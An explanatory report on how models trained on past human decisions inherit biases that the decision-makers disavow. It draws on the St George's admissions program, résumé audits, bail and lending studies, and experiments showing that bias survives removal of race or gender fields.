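# Machine learning from human decisions and the biases the decision-makers reject

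## What does it mean for a model to inherit a bias that people reject?

Inherited bias is a difference between groups in a model's output that the model learned from biased human decisions. It can arise when an organisation trains a model on its own records of whom it hired, admitted, lent to or released on bail, or when developers train an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. In many of these settings, the decision-makers or their employers officially reject discrimination by race or sex, so a model that closely imitates the decisions can violate their own stated rules. Biased records do not always produce a biased model, so whether a particular model has inherited a bias is an empirical question.

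An early, well-documented case is St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which by 1982 was using a computer program to carry out the first round of its admissions.

### The program at St George's

The school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Its selectors read the written applications, interviewed about a quarter of the applicants, and offered places to roughly 70% of those they interviewed, so most rejections were based on the written application alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, wanted to reduce the work of screening and hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms, then wrote a program that, in his words, mimicked them.

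*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a March editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The national application form had no question about race, so the school deduced race from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and lost three on average for being a woman.

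*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes a test that Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, made in November 1986. He asked William Evans, an administrator who was processing applications, to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the first version would have got an interview and the second a rejection. The gap of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties in the magazine's much later account, which gives some reason to trust those figures.

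Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. In *Medical school admissions*, published in February 1988, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to the figures in Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but it equals roughly one in eight of the 500 or so interviews the school held each year. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, attributes all 60 cases to race. The Commission chose not to serve the formal notice that the Act allowed. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered from it, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

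Lowry and Macpherson conclude from the correlation that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They are probably right, but the correlation alone is not enough to show it. Suppose that 12% of applicants belong to a minority, that the panel marks each of them down by one standard deviation of its grades, and that minority status is unrelated to everything else on the form. A program that left out the racial penalty but otherwise copied the panel would still correlate with the panel's grades at √(1 − 0.12 × 0.88), or about 0.95. A program that doubled the penalty would reach about 0.96, so either program could have passed Franglen's test.

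The origin of the rules is better evidence of inheritance. IEEE Spectrum reports that when internal reviewers noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that he had derived those rules from earlier admissions data and that their effect would be marginal. When Collier confronted him, he replied, "It used to be worse", which could refer to an earlier version of the program or to the selectors before it.

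### Learning from examples

Franglen worked out his rules by hand. A modern system finds them automatically, by supervised learning, but the parts are the same. An *example* is one past case, here one applicant's file. The *features* are the facts about the case that go into the model, such as academic record, sex, surname and place of birth. The *label* is the answer attached to the example, here the panel's grade. Training searches for a formula *f* that turns the features *x* of each past case into something close to its label *y*, often by minimizing the sum of the squared errors, Σ(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². For a new applicant, the formula then gives a *prediction* of the grade that the panel would have given. The procedure does not check whether the panel graded well.

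The school wanted students who would do well in medicine, and it used the panel's grades as a *proxy label*, a label used in place of the thing one wants to know. Any proxy has some error. If the errors affect everyone alike, a model trained on enough examples will tend to average them out. *Label bias* is the more troublesome case, in which the error depends on group membership. At St George's, the same grade meant different things for a man called Smith and a woman with a non-European name, because she had needed a stronger file to get it.

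One repair would be to train on something closer to the real aim, such as students' results at the end of the course, but St George's could observe those results only for the students it had admitted. Such records have *selective labels*, meaning that an earlier decision-maker determined whose outcomes could be observed. Applicants whom the program wrongly kept from interview left no results at St George's that could have shown the mistake, unless they later got in by another route.

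Another natural repair, deleting the sensitive information, may not remove the bias. The St George's application form never contained race, but Franglen's program used an explicit rule to infer it from surname and birthplace. These were *proxy features*, inputs from which one can infer group membership when it isn't recorded. Later systems can make such inferences without an explicit rule. *Incident 43*, the AI Incident Database's entry on St George's, lists Amazon's experimental hiring tool as a similar case.

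Two further terms come from discrimination law, where the tests are stricter than these short definitions. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of group membership. The file that scored 19 and then 37 is a clear example. *Disparate impact* means a practice that looks neutral but burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. If the school had dropped its racial categories and instead taken points off for birth outside Britain, whatever the applicant's race, the rule would have looked neutral but still fallen mostly on minorities. Lowry and Macpherson reject one justification that a school might offer, the need for good English, arguing that everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of the language.

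### Conduct, norm and outcome

In 1979 there were at least three things that the school could have asked a program to compute.

Franglen chose to have his program predict what the selectors would do, because their gradings were already on file and he could check the program against them. People who build machine learning systems often make the same choice for the same reason.

A program could be built to follow what the selectors, or the institution and the law above them, said ought to be done. A rule that a person, institution or law openly professes is a *stated norm*. Section 17 of the Race Relations Act 1976 already forbade colleges to discriminate by race, directly or indirectly. After the inquiry, the government said in *St George's Medical School*, a written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, that higher education should be open to all who can benefit, "irrespective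 of gender or ethnic origin", and that institutions in general fully shared that commitment. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. A program built to this norm would have given Collier's test file the same score both times.

It is less certain what the individual selectors professed before 1986. Younge cites a Commission review from that year, *Words or deeds*, which found that most higher education institutions had equal opportunities policies or were introducing them, and also found "a lack of understanding". This is evidence about institutions rather than individual selectors. Some staff at St George's plainly did not hold the norm at all. Collier recalls that after the exposure, people told him poor-quality minority students would now overrun the school.

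The school could also have asked for a prediction of who would become good students and eventually good doctors. The selectors seem to have erred by that standard too. Clearing is the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are known, and 37% of non-Caucasian students had entered through it, compared with 11% of Caucasians. According to Younge, non-Caucasian candidates got the grades and came in through clearing, so the first screen had been marking down people whom the school was later glad to take. The figures are only suggestive, because they do not show how many of the clearing entrants the program had previously rejected, and applicants end up in clearing for other reasons too.

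A program trained on real outcomes will sometimes be fair, but its predictions can also be accurate and still violate a norm. Lowry and Macpherson say that women doctors are more likely to want time off for family commitments. They call this an unpopular but valid point, and argue that the remedy is to provide crèches, not to refuse to appoint women. If they are right about time off, a program that accurately predicted years of uninterrupted service would score women lower, which would violate the norm that sex should not affect who gets an interview. Someone has to decide which outcome to predict, and whether to use an accurate prediction that violates the norm.

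The three targets would have produced three different programs from the same forms. People who complain that a model is biased often don't say which target they mean. The St George's program did well by the first target, which is why the school adopted it.

### Why people do what they say they reject

A gap between what people say they believe and what they do can have at least four explanations, which imply different things about those people. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the school is hypocritical.

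Some people profess a norm only because the law or their employer expects it, and act on another view. There are signs of this at St George's. In 1984 Evans raised concerns about the program within the school. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's line manager told him to keep such matters confidential so that Collier would not hear of them. This suggests that the manager saw something wrong with the program, since people rarely need to hide a procedure they think is fine from the one colleague known for his work on discrimination.

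Others sincerely reject a bias, know they are acting on it, and do so anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. A selector with hundreds of forms to read might notice himself passing quickly over an unfamiliar name, disapprove, and do it again the next evening. The record contains no such admission. The closest evidence is the Commission's criticism of staff who knew what the program contained but failed to report the bias, and fear for their careers would explain their silence just as well as weakness of will would.

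A third possibility is that people do not know their own bias. A selector may sincerely believe that he judges only the academic record and the personal statement, while the name at the top of the form affects the grade he gives. The school's official defence was that it did not know what was in the program. According to Younge, it said that it had no idea the program had a racial element, and that nobody had raised the point when the program came up for review. This fits badly with the internal review that noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, and with Collier's statement that a senior committee had examined the program before its adoption and seen nothing wrong. Ignorance is easier to believe of the many staff who, the Commission found, had never looked at what the program contained. None of this shows whether the selectors of the 1970s, whose habits Franglen had written down, knew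 what they were doing.

Finally, there may have been a pattern that nobody was in a position to see. Each selector handles only some of the forms and adjusts a few grades slightly, perhaps for reasons that sound respectable in each case, so the discrimination appears only in the total. The conditions for this were certainly present. The application form did not record race, so no one knew what proportion of applicants came from minorities, and without that figure the make-up of the student body meant little. It even looked reassuring, since 12% of the students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Franglen's program accidentally turned a habit spread across many decisions into a number that anyone who looked could read off a screen.

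Only the insincere are clearly hypocrites. The weak-willed hold the norm and knowingly break it, and the other two kinds of people would be surprised, perhaps appalled, to see the totals of their own decisions. This report uses *disavowed bias* for all four situations, meaning a bias in people's conduct that they or their institution say they reject. The term doesn't specify why the conduct and the stated norm differ, which seems right for a school where one manager was keeping a secret that many of his colleagues didn't know existed. The Commission treated the pattern's invisibility as a problem to fix and recommended that the national application form start asking about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minority applicants would have to identify themselves to be protected.

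## How do we know that the human decisions were biased?

Collier exposed bias in the program at St George's by entering the same applicant twice and changing only sex and race. He could hardly have run that test on the human selectors, because anyone who had already graded a file might recognise it the second time. Counting their past rejections would not have shown whether they were biased either, because minority applicants might have had weaker files, and an outsider who sees less than the decision-maker saw can rarely rule that out.

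A *correspondence audit* avoids both difficulties. Researchers send matched applications to many employers, vary only a signal of group membership, and compare the replies.

### Sending out matched applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran an experiment of this kind in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and past employers between the two cities so that no résumé still matched its owner. They sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker pool before assigning new names. From Massachusetts birth certificates, they chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such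 as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people don't perceive that way.

For each newspaper advertisement, they usually picked four suitable résumés, two from each pool, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair would carry a Black-sounding name. They used separate voicemail numbers to help trace the replies. In all, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements.

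Drawing the names at random justifies a causal claim. In ordinary hiring records, names are correlated with schooling, address, work history and much else. In the experiment, the same résumé goes out sometimes as Emily Walsh and sometimes as Lakisha Washington, so across thousands of résumés the two sets are alike on average in everything but the name. Let *Y*(W) be 1 if an employer would call back a given résumé under a white-sounding name and 0 if not, and let *Y*(B) be the same for that résumé under a Black-sounding name. Researchers can observe only one of the two for each résumé, but because chance alone decides which one, the difference between the two callback rates is an unbiased estimate of the average of *Y*(W) − *Y*(B), the effect of the name.

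Resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. A white-sounding name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Higher-quality resumes received 27% more callbacks than lower-quality ones when the name sounded white, but only 8% more when it sounded Black, and that 8% difference could easily be due to chance.

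Later audits mostly find smaller relative gaps in the same direction. *Do black lives matter to employers?* describes an experiment in Boston and Philadelphia with fictitious applicants who had worked in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, 24.5% of the white applicants and 17.9% of the Black applicants got a positive response, a ratio of 1.37. This is almost the same as the average in a 2017 meta-analysis of American field experiments by Quillian and colleagues, which found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks. The meta-analysis also found no change in discrimination against Black applicants between 1989 and 2015. The Civil Rights Act had forbidden racial discrimination in employment since 1964, so the discrimination persisted throughout that period despite a stated norm against it.

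The largest of these experiments found a smaller relative gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large American companies, starting in late 2019 and pausing for the pandemic. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The adjusted gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. Other recent audits found a similar gap in percentage points. The relative gap is smaller here because these firms replied to far more applicants overall, and perhaps also because very large employers discriminate less.

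There is less evidence on hiring in the past two years. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports on résumé audits covering 9,220 openings, but the fieldwork dates from 2016 and 2017. Some of the newest audits, such as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), test language models instead of human recruiters.

### What a name might convey besides race

An employer who reads "Latoya" or "Tyrone" may infer a poor background as well as race, and might be reacting to class alone. The names used in the 2004 experiment give some basis for this worry. Among white girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 83.9% had mothers who had finished high school, but the figure was 91.7% for those with names used in the experiment. Children with the experiment's Black names were less likely than Black children overall to have mothers who had finished high school, though the difference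 was negligible for the male names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class rather than race by comparing names within each race. Black children named Kenya or Jamal had better-educated mothers than those named Latonya or Leroy. If class mattered to employers, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks, but in all four combinations of race and sex the correlation was, if anything, negative. A good address should also have helped Black applicants more than white ones, by offsetting any inference of poverty, but it didn't. Kline and colleagues used far more names, about 500 full names for each race and sex, and could not reject the hypothesis that names within a group all had the same effect. This doesn't prove that the effects were the same, but class alone could now explain the racial gap only if employers noticed the average class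 difference between Black and white names and ignored the differences within each group. The 2016–17 audits used only two names for each combination of ethnicity and sex, so they are much less suited to this kind of check.

The economist James Heckman raised a subtler objection, about variance. Suppose an employer calls back an applicant when *x* + *u* exceeds some bar *c*, where *x* is the quality that the researchers have matched and *u* is whatever else the employer sees or reads into the application. Suppose also that *u* averages zero for both groups but has a different spread, σ. If *u* follows a normal curve, the chance of a callback is

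1 − Φ((*c* − *x*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When most applicants fall short of the bar, the group with the wider spread gets more callbacks, because more of its members land far enough above the average to clear it. The effect can be large. A callback rate of 9.65% puts the bar 1.30 standard deviations above the matched quality, and a rate of 6.45% puts it 1.52 above. So if *u* had a spread about 14% smaller for Black applicants, the model would reproduce the whole gap of 2004 without any employer rating Black applicants lower on average.

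This is a serious problem for audits that send trained actors to interviews, because the actors differ in ways that no researcher can match. It is less serious for an audit on paper. There the random draw equalises everything on the page except the name, so a difference in spread can only come from what employers infer from the name, and an employer who makes that inference is still treating people differently by race. The model also predicts that a better résumé should raise callbacks proportionally more for the group with the smaller spread, which here would be Black applicants. In the 2004 results, callbacks rose by 8% for Black names and 27% for white names, the opposite of the prediction, though the estimate for Black names is too imprecise to rule the prediction out. Heckman's argument still limits how far the results generalise. If the applicants were strong enough that most of them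 cleared the bar, the same difference in spread would favour Black applicants, so the gap measured at one level of quality may not hold at another.

An audit of this kind also measures only callbacks, not hires, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they cannot convert their result into a gap in jobs or wages. Fewer interviews should normally lead to fewer offers, unless employers make up the difference later. Pager, Western and Bonikowski (2009) got closer to the final decision by sending matched applicants in person to hundreds of entry-level jobs, and found that Black applicants were half as likely as equally qualified white applicants to receive a callback or a job offer. In-person testers know the purpose of the study, however, and this may affect how they behave. The difference between callbacks and hires hardly matters for a model trained to copy first-round screening, as the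 one at St George's was, because the callback is the decision that the model learns.

### Dislike or inference

Economists divide discrimination into two kinds by motive. *Taste-based discrimination* comes from preferences unrelated to productivity, such as dislike of a group or a wish to work with people like oneself. *Statistical discrimination* comes from using group membership to guess at something the employer can't observe, such as skill or reliability. According to *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination*, correspondence tests have been very successful at showing that discrimination exists but less successful at distinguishing between the two kinds.

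The 2004 results don't fit either explanation well. An employer who doubts the unseen skills of Black applicants should find a certificate or a good work record especially reassuring, yet credentials helped Black applicants less than white ones. An employer who simply dislikes Black applicants loses more by rejecting better ones, so the gap should narrow among stronger applicants, but it widened. Neither explanation easily accounts for a gap of about the same size across very different occupations, although an employer's own dislike might not depend on the job. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers with too many résumés use quick rules and stop reading some of them at the name. A recruiter who did this could honestly report that she never weighed race against qualifications, because she hadn't read the qualifications.

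Kline and colleagues note that American law generally forbids differential treatment, whatever the motive. The motive matters more to whether people would disown the treatment. A manager who would be ashamed of disliking Black applicants might defend a statistical inference about them as common sense, though he might stop if someone reminded him of the company's policy.

### What employers said and what they did

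Audits measure conduct. To call a bias disavowed, one also needs to know what the same people or institutions profess.

In the 2004 experiment, 29% of the employers called themselves an "Equal Opportunity Employer" in their advertisements. The racial gap at these employers was no smaller than elsewhere, and the point estimate was somewhat larger. This is fairly direct evidence that an employer's stated norm need not influence the person who sorts the résumés, but it doesn't show what that person believed, since the phrase may have come from the legal department. The gap was also no smaller at federal contractors, which the government can audit for discrimination. Contractors did have a smaller gap in the later, much larger study of big companies, so formal commitments may have some effect when an agency checks on them.

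*The mark of a criminal record* describes the sociologist Devah Pager's audit of 350 employers in Milwaukee. A pair of white testers applied for jobs at 150 of them, and a pair of Black testers applied at the other 200. In each pair, one man, chosen at random, presented himself as having a criminal record. In spring 2002, Pager surveyed the employers by telephone, and 177 of them, about half, completed the survey. Interviewers described "Chad", a 23-year-old with good references who had been released a month earlier after serving 12 months in prison for a drug felony. They gave Chad the same race as the testers the employer had met, and asked how likely the employer would be to hire him.

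Pager and her colleague Lincoln Quillian published the comparison in 2005. In the survey, 62% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad. In the audit, 17% of the white testers with a record and 5% of the Black testers with one had received callbacks. Among the 156 employers with usable data from both, survey answers and callbacks were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.012). Later authors often cite the result as proof that survey answers poorly predict what people do.

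Brauer, Day and Hammond point out in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* that the 156 employers made only 11 callbacks in total to testers with a criminal record. With so few callbacks, the study would probably have missed a link between employers' stated willingness to hire people with a record and their callbacks, even if one existed. The paper's reanalysis could not rule out a strong link.

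Ordinary competition for jobs explains part of the gap between employers' stated willingness to hire someone like Chad (62%) and the callback rates for testers with a record (17% and 5%). Even testers with no record got callbacks only 34% of the time if they were white and 14% if they were Black. An employer can be sincerely willing to hire someone like Chad and still call a different applicant, and every employer in this design had at least one comparable applicant with a clean record. The racial comparison is also limited, because the two teams consisted of different men and went to different employers.

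The study does establish that employers' stated willingness to hire greatly overstated the chance of a callback, most of all for Black applicants. It remains the most direct comparison of what the same employers said and did. However, it concerns criminal records more than race, and it can't show that any particular employer who talked fairly acted unfairly. The same doubt applies to newer work based on hypothetical candidates. *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* presents 15,036 evaluations of invented candidates by 2,506 recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania, collected in 2024 and 2025. The data can show how recruiters rate candidates they know are invented, which may differ from how they treat real applicants.

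### Bail and lending

Researchers can't send fictitious defendants to a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether a person goes free until trial. They have to use real cases, in which Black and white defendants may differ in their risk of misconduct, such as failing to return to court, and a judge may properly consider that risk. The labels are also selective, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

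Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that measuring discrimination requires only one number missing from the data for each race, the share of all its defendants who would commit misconduct if all were released. An invented example shows why this is enough.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 30, of whom 18 released (60%) | 40, of whom 20 released (50%) |
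| Would not | 70, of whom 62 released (89%) | 60, of whom 50 released (83%) |
| All | 80 released | 70 released |

The court's records show how many people were released in each row, because misconduct by released people comes to light. If we also know the true risk in each group, 30% in A and 40% in B, we can calculate the rest of the table. The raw gap in release rates between the groups is 10 percentage points. Among people of the same risk, the gap is 10 points in the first row and about 5 in the second, which averages to roughly 7 when each row is weighted by its share of all defendants. The remaining 3 points arise because the groups differ in risk.

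Researchers can estimate the missing number when courts assign cases to judges almost at random, because lenient and strict judges then see much the same mix of defendants. They track how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes from stricter to more lenient judges, then extend that line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point is the average risk of the whole group. Doing this separately for each race gives the two figures needed for the table. The answer depends on how far researchers have to extend the line beyond the most lenient real judge.

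Arnold and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City comes from disparate impact and not from differences in risk. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), they used a more detailed model to look for the causes and found both racial bias and statistical discrimination. The statistical discrimination arose because Black defendants had a higher average risk and because judges had less precise signals about the risk of individual Black defendants.

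This quantity is broader than what an audit measures because, as Arnold and colleagues explain, it includes indirect discrimination through characteristics that look racially neutral. A judge who ignored race but detained everyone without a steady job could produce part of the gap, if employment differed by race more than risk did. The judge would sincerely deny treating Black defendants differently, and would be right in the narrow sense that he ignored race. He has broken a norm he professes only if that norm covers disparate impact.

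Lenders may reject Black applicants more often because they have, on average, lower incomes, heavier debts or shorter credit histories, so a raw gap in approvals mixes discrimination with differences in credit risk. In the 1990s, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected many financial details missing from public mortgage records. After they adjusted for these details, the racial gap in refusals shrank considerably but did not disappear. The remaining gap is evidence of unequal treatment, though it could also reflect a variable that lenders saw and the economists did not. Adjusting for a detail can also hide the harm it does if lenders give it heavy weight and it predicts race better than it predicts repayment.

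Comparing default rates among all approved borrowers doesn't reliably show bias either. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, whatever their race. If most white applicants have a risk of 2% and most Black applicants a risk of 8%, the approved Black borrowers will default more often. That might suggest that the lender favoured them, even though the threshold was the same for everyone. To test whether the threshold was the same, researchers need to compare borrowers who were only just approved, or use something like the random assignment of judges. Arnold and colleagues plan to extend their method to lending, among other areas.

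### From the average employer to a single one

A company trains a hiring model on its own records, and an average across employers is a poor guide to what those records contain. Kline and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much firms differ. They aimed to send each company about 1,000 applications, spread over 125 jobs in different counties, so that the habits of one manager or one town would average out. Chance alone would make the results vary from firm to firm, so they subtracted the variation expected from sampling error. The remaining standard deviation across firms was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap of 2.1.

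Discrimination was therefore concentrated, with the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The Gini coefficient was about 0.4, which means discrimination was roughly as unequally distributed among these companies as income is among American households. Customer-facing businesses, including car dealers and some kinds of shop, were overrepresented among the firms that discriminated most. Firms that handled recruitment centrally had much smaller gaps in contact rates between Black and white applicants. The gaps differed little according to which software company supplied a firm's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms were not the main source of the variation.

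An average can hide bias at individual firms, and this is clearer for sex than for race. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the standard deviation of the gap across firms was 2.7 percentage points, larger than for race. Two companies that each trained a model on their own decisions could therefore get models with opposite biases.

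Even an experiment this large could identify only some of the firms responsible. The researchers named 23 of the 108 as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should leave about one false accusation among the 23. Some of the other 85 may also discriminate. The precision of the overall estimate implies a standard error of around 1.8 points for a typical firm, so a conventional significance test would miss a firm with exactly the average gap more than three times in four. Within the 23 firms, the data establish only that there was discrimination in at least 20% of jobs, so a company's records may mix biased decisions with many fair ones.

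An employer's own files would also contain different cases from those in the audits. The audits used plausible but invented applicants for entry-level jobs, while the employer's records may include senior posts, internal candidates and people whom a current employee recommended. Its real applicants did not receive their names at random. Unless the employer happened to assign files to recruiters at random, as some courts assign defendants to judges, it would struggle, as an outsider would, to tell a biased decision from a weaker application, even though it has more information, because it has no experiment. One proposed solution is to train a model on the files and use it to detect the bias.

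## How does a model learn the bias, even when race or sex is removed from the data?

A model trained on an employer's files learns whatever helps it predict the decisions in them, including any consistent bias. It is hard to measure how much bias the model learns from real files because nobody knows how biased the original decisions were. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* by adding a bias of known size to real admissions scores.

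### An admissions experiment with a known bias

The researchers started with 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the applicants' true quality. The officers may have been biased themselves, but their scores gave a fixed point of comparison.

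The researchers then distorted the labels by adding a random amount averaging *b* points to each man's score and subtracting a random amount, also averaging *b*, from each woman's. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5. The distortion opens a gap averaging 2*b* between men and women.

They converted the documents into *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. To the roughly 1,000 numbers for each applicant, they added some structured data but left out gender. They then fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on large weights, to predict the distorted scores.

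Finally, they ran a correspondence audit on the model. Using language models, they produced a male and a female version of each application, changing pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", and memberships of fraternities and sororities. They also replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant of the appropriate gender from the same country. The bias of a model *h* is the average difference between its two scores:

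bias(*h*) = E[*h*(male version) − *h*(female version)],

where E means the average over all applicants. A positive number favours men.

### Three quantities that determine the model's bias

Call the true score *Y* and the distortion *B*. The best prediction of *Y* + *B* is the best prediction of *Y* plus the best prediction of *B*. The model has no gender column, but its inputs imply some probability, π, that the applicant is a man. If the distortion depends only on gender, the best guess at *B* is

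(average *B* for women) + π × (average *B* for men − average *B* for women).

Changing an application from its female to its male version raises π, and this raises the guess in proportion. The model's bias is therefore its bias under true labels, plus the gap in distortion between the groups, multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal group membership:

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[*B* | man] − E[*B* | woman]) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)].

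ν is the model trained on distorted scores, and μ is the same kind of model trained on true ones. The last factor, the group signal, is 0 if changing the gendered cues makes no difference to π, and 1 if it moves π from 0 to 1.

Isley and colleagues estimated the group signal at 0.912. The baseline, bias(μ), was −0.67, meaning that a model trained on the undistorted scores favoured women by 0.67 points. With *b* = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 1 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favour of men. The biases measured in their fitted models matched the formula almost perfectly across the whole range of *b*.

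The two terms can also cancel. At *b* = 0.37, the formula gives a bias of zero, even though the labels favour men by more than 0.7 points. An employer who audited such a model and found no bias could not conclude that its past decisions were fair.

To see the effect on admissions, the researchers admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The share of women fell steeply as *b* rose, reaching effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model replaced stronger women with weaker men. A *b* of 2.5 is extreme, because it creates a five-point gap on a scale where most applicants are within seven points of one another.

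Real biases are also less uniform than this one. The derivation requires that, once gender is known, the distortion is unrelated to anything in the application. But in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, the racial gap was wider among the better résumés. With labels like those, the formula would only be approximate, and a model could also learn which members of the group the recruiters penalised most.

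### Why deleting the column fails

If the model had been given each applicant's gender, and the audit had changed that entry too, the group signal would have been 1 and the model would have inherited the entire gap of 2*b*. Without gender, it still inherited 91% of the gap. This happens because training only rewards accurate predictions of the labels, and if the labels favour men, any combination of inputs that indicates a man makes the predictions more accurate.

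Models that predicted gender from the embeddings of the master's applications had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.6%. This means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, the models would rate the man as more likely to be male in all but about one of every 250 pairs. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

Much of this signal comes from obvious cues such as names and pronouns. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", and neutralised the other cues they had identified. New models trained to predict gender from the redacted text still reached an AUC of 81.2%.

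One can roughly estimate how much bias would still get through. The distortion widens the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores by 2*b* times the difference in their average π. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the evidence of gender in their files follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each gender. An AUC of 99.6% then corresponds to a difference in average π of about 0.91, very close to the group signal measured in the audit, and an AUC of 81.2% to about 0.29. On these assumptions, women would still bear nearly three-tenths of the inherited penalty after redaction.

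A simulation with hospital records gave a similar proportion. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, took real nursing notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients in Boston and removed explicit mentions of race. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment, then invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions recommended the treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-percentage-point gap in the training data produced a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points. Models could predict race from the hospital's redacted notes with an AUC of up to 0.83, for which the bell-curve calculation gives a proportion of about 0.33.

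Redaction also makes the remaining bias harder to find. An audit that swaps the names and pronouns in an application and compares the scores will always show zero bias, because the two versions are identical after redaction. But real men's and women's applications still differ in other ways, and the model can use those differences to give women lower scores.

### Where the remaining signal comes from

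Some of the remaining clues to race are relevant to the decision and some aren't. In the nursing notes, mentions of sickle cell disease and asthma pointed to Black patients, as expected, since both conditions are more common among them. Mentions of bruising and pale skin pointed to white patients, perhaps because nurses missed these signs on darker skin. Even among married women, notes on white patients were more likely to mention a husband (64%, compared with 50% for Black patients). When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC for predicting race fell only from 0.83 to 0.73.

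Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that human experts could not tell if a model was relying on race. Their choice of notes weakens the comparison between the physicians and the model. They picked four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model did no better than chance on these notes either. Still, the physicians' uncertainty suggests that a person's failure to see signs of race in a redacted file doesn't show that a model can't find any.

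A model can also infer gender from a résumé after the obvious cues are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched each man with a woman of similar experience, education and skills, so that the models would not just detect that men and women do different jobs. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, a model based on word counts still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and a neural language model reached 0.82. They had to delete the 40,000 most predictive terms to lower the neural model's AUC to 0.54. They did not retrain it after each deletion, so a newly trained model might have found other cues.

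Deleting that much text also removes information about the job. Parasurama and Sedoc found that they could reduce the AUC to about 0.7 before their screening model got worse. But they judged the screening model by how well it predicted which applicants the firms had called back. If the firms' recruiters were biased, the model may have lost some of its accuracy because it reproduced less of their bias.

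Software used to write a résumé can add a group signal that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several language models identical job profiles with different names and asked for résumés in German. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Gender was still predictable, with an AUC of about 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Gemini, largely because the models tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, and chose other words for men. Whether the name was German or Turkish was barely predictable. Leininger and colleagues point out that a recoverable signal is a precondition for bias but doesn't prove that anyone discriminates. In the decomposition, the group signal is multiplied by the gap in the labels, so even a large signal adds nothing when that gap is zero.

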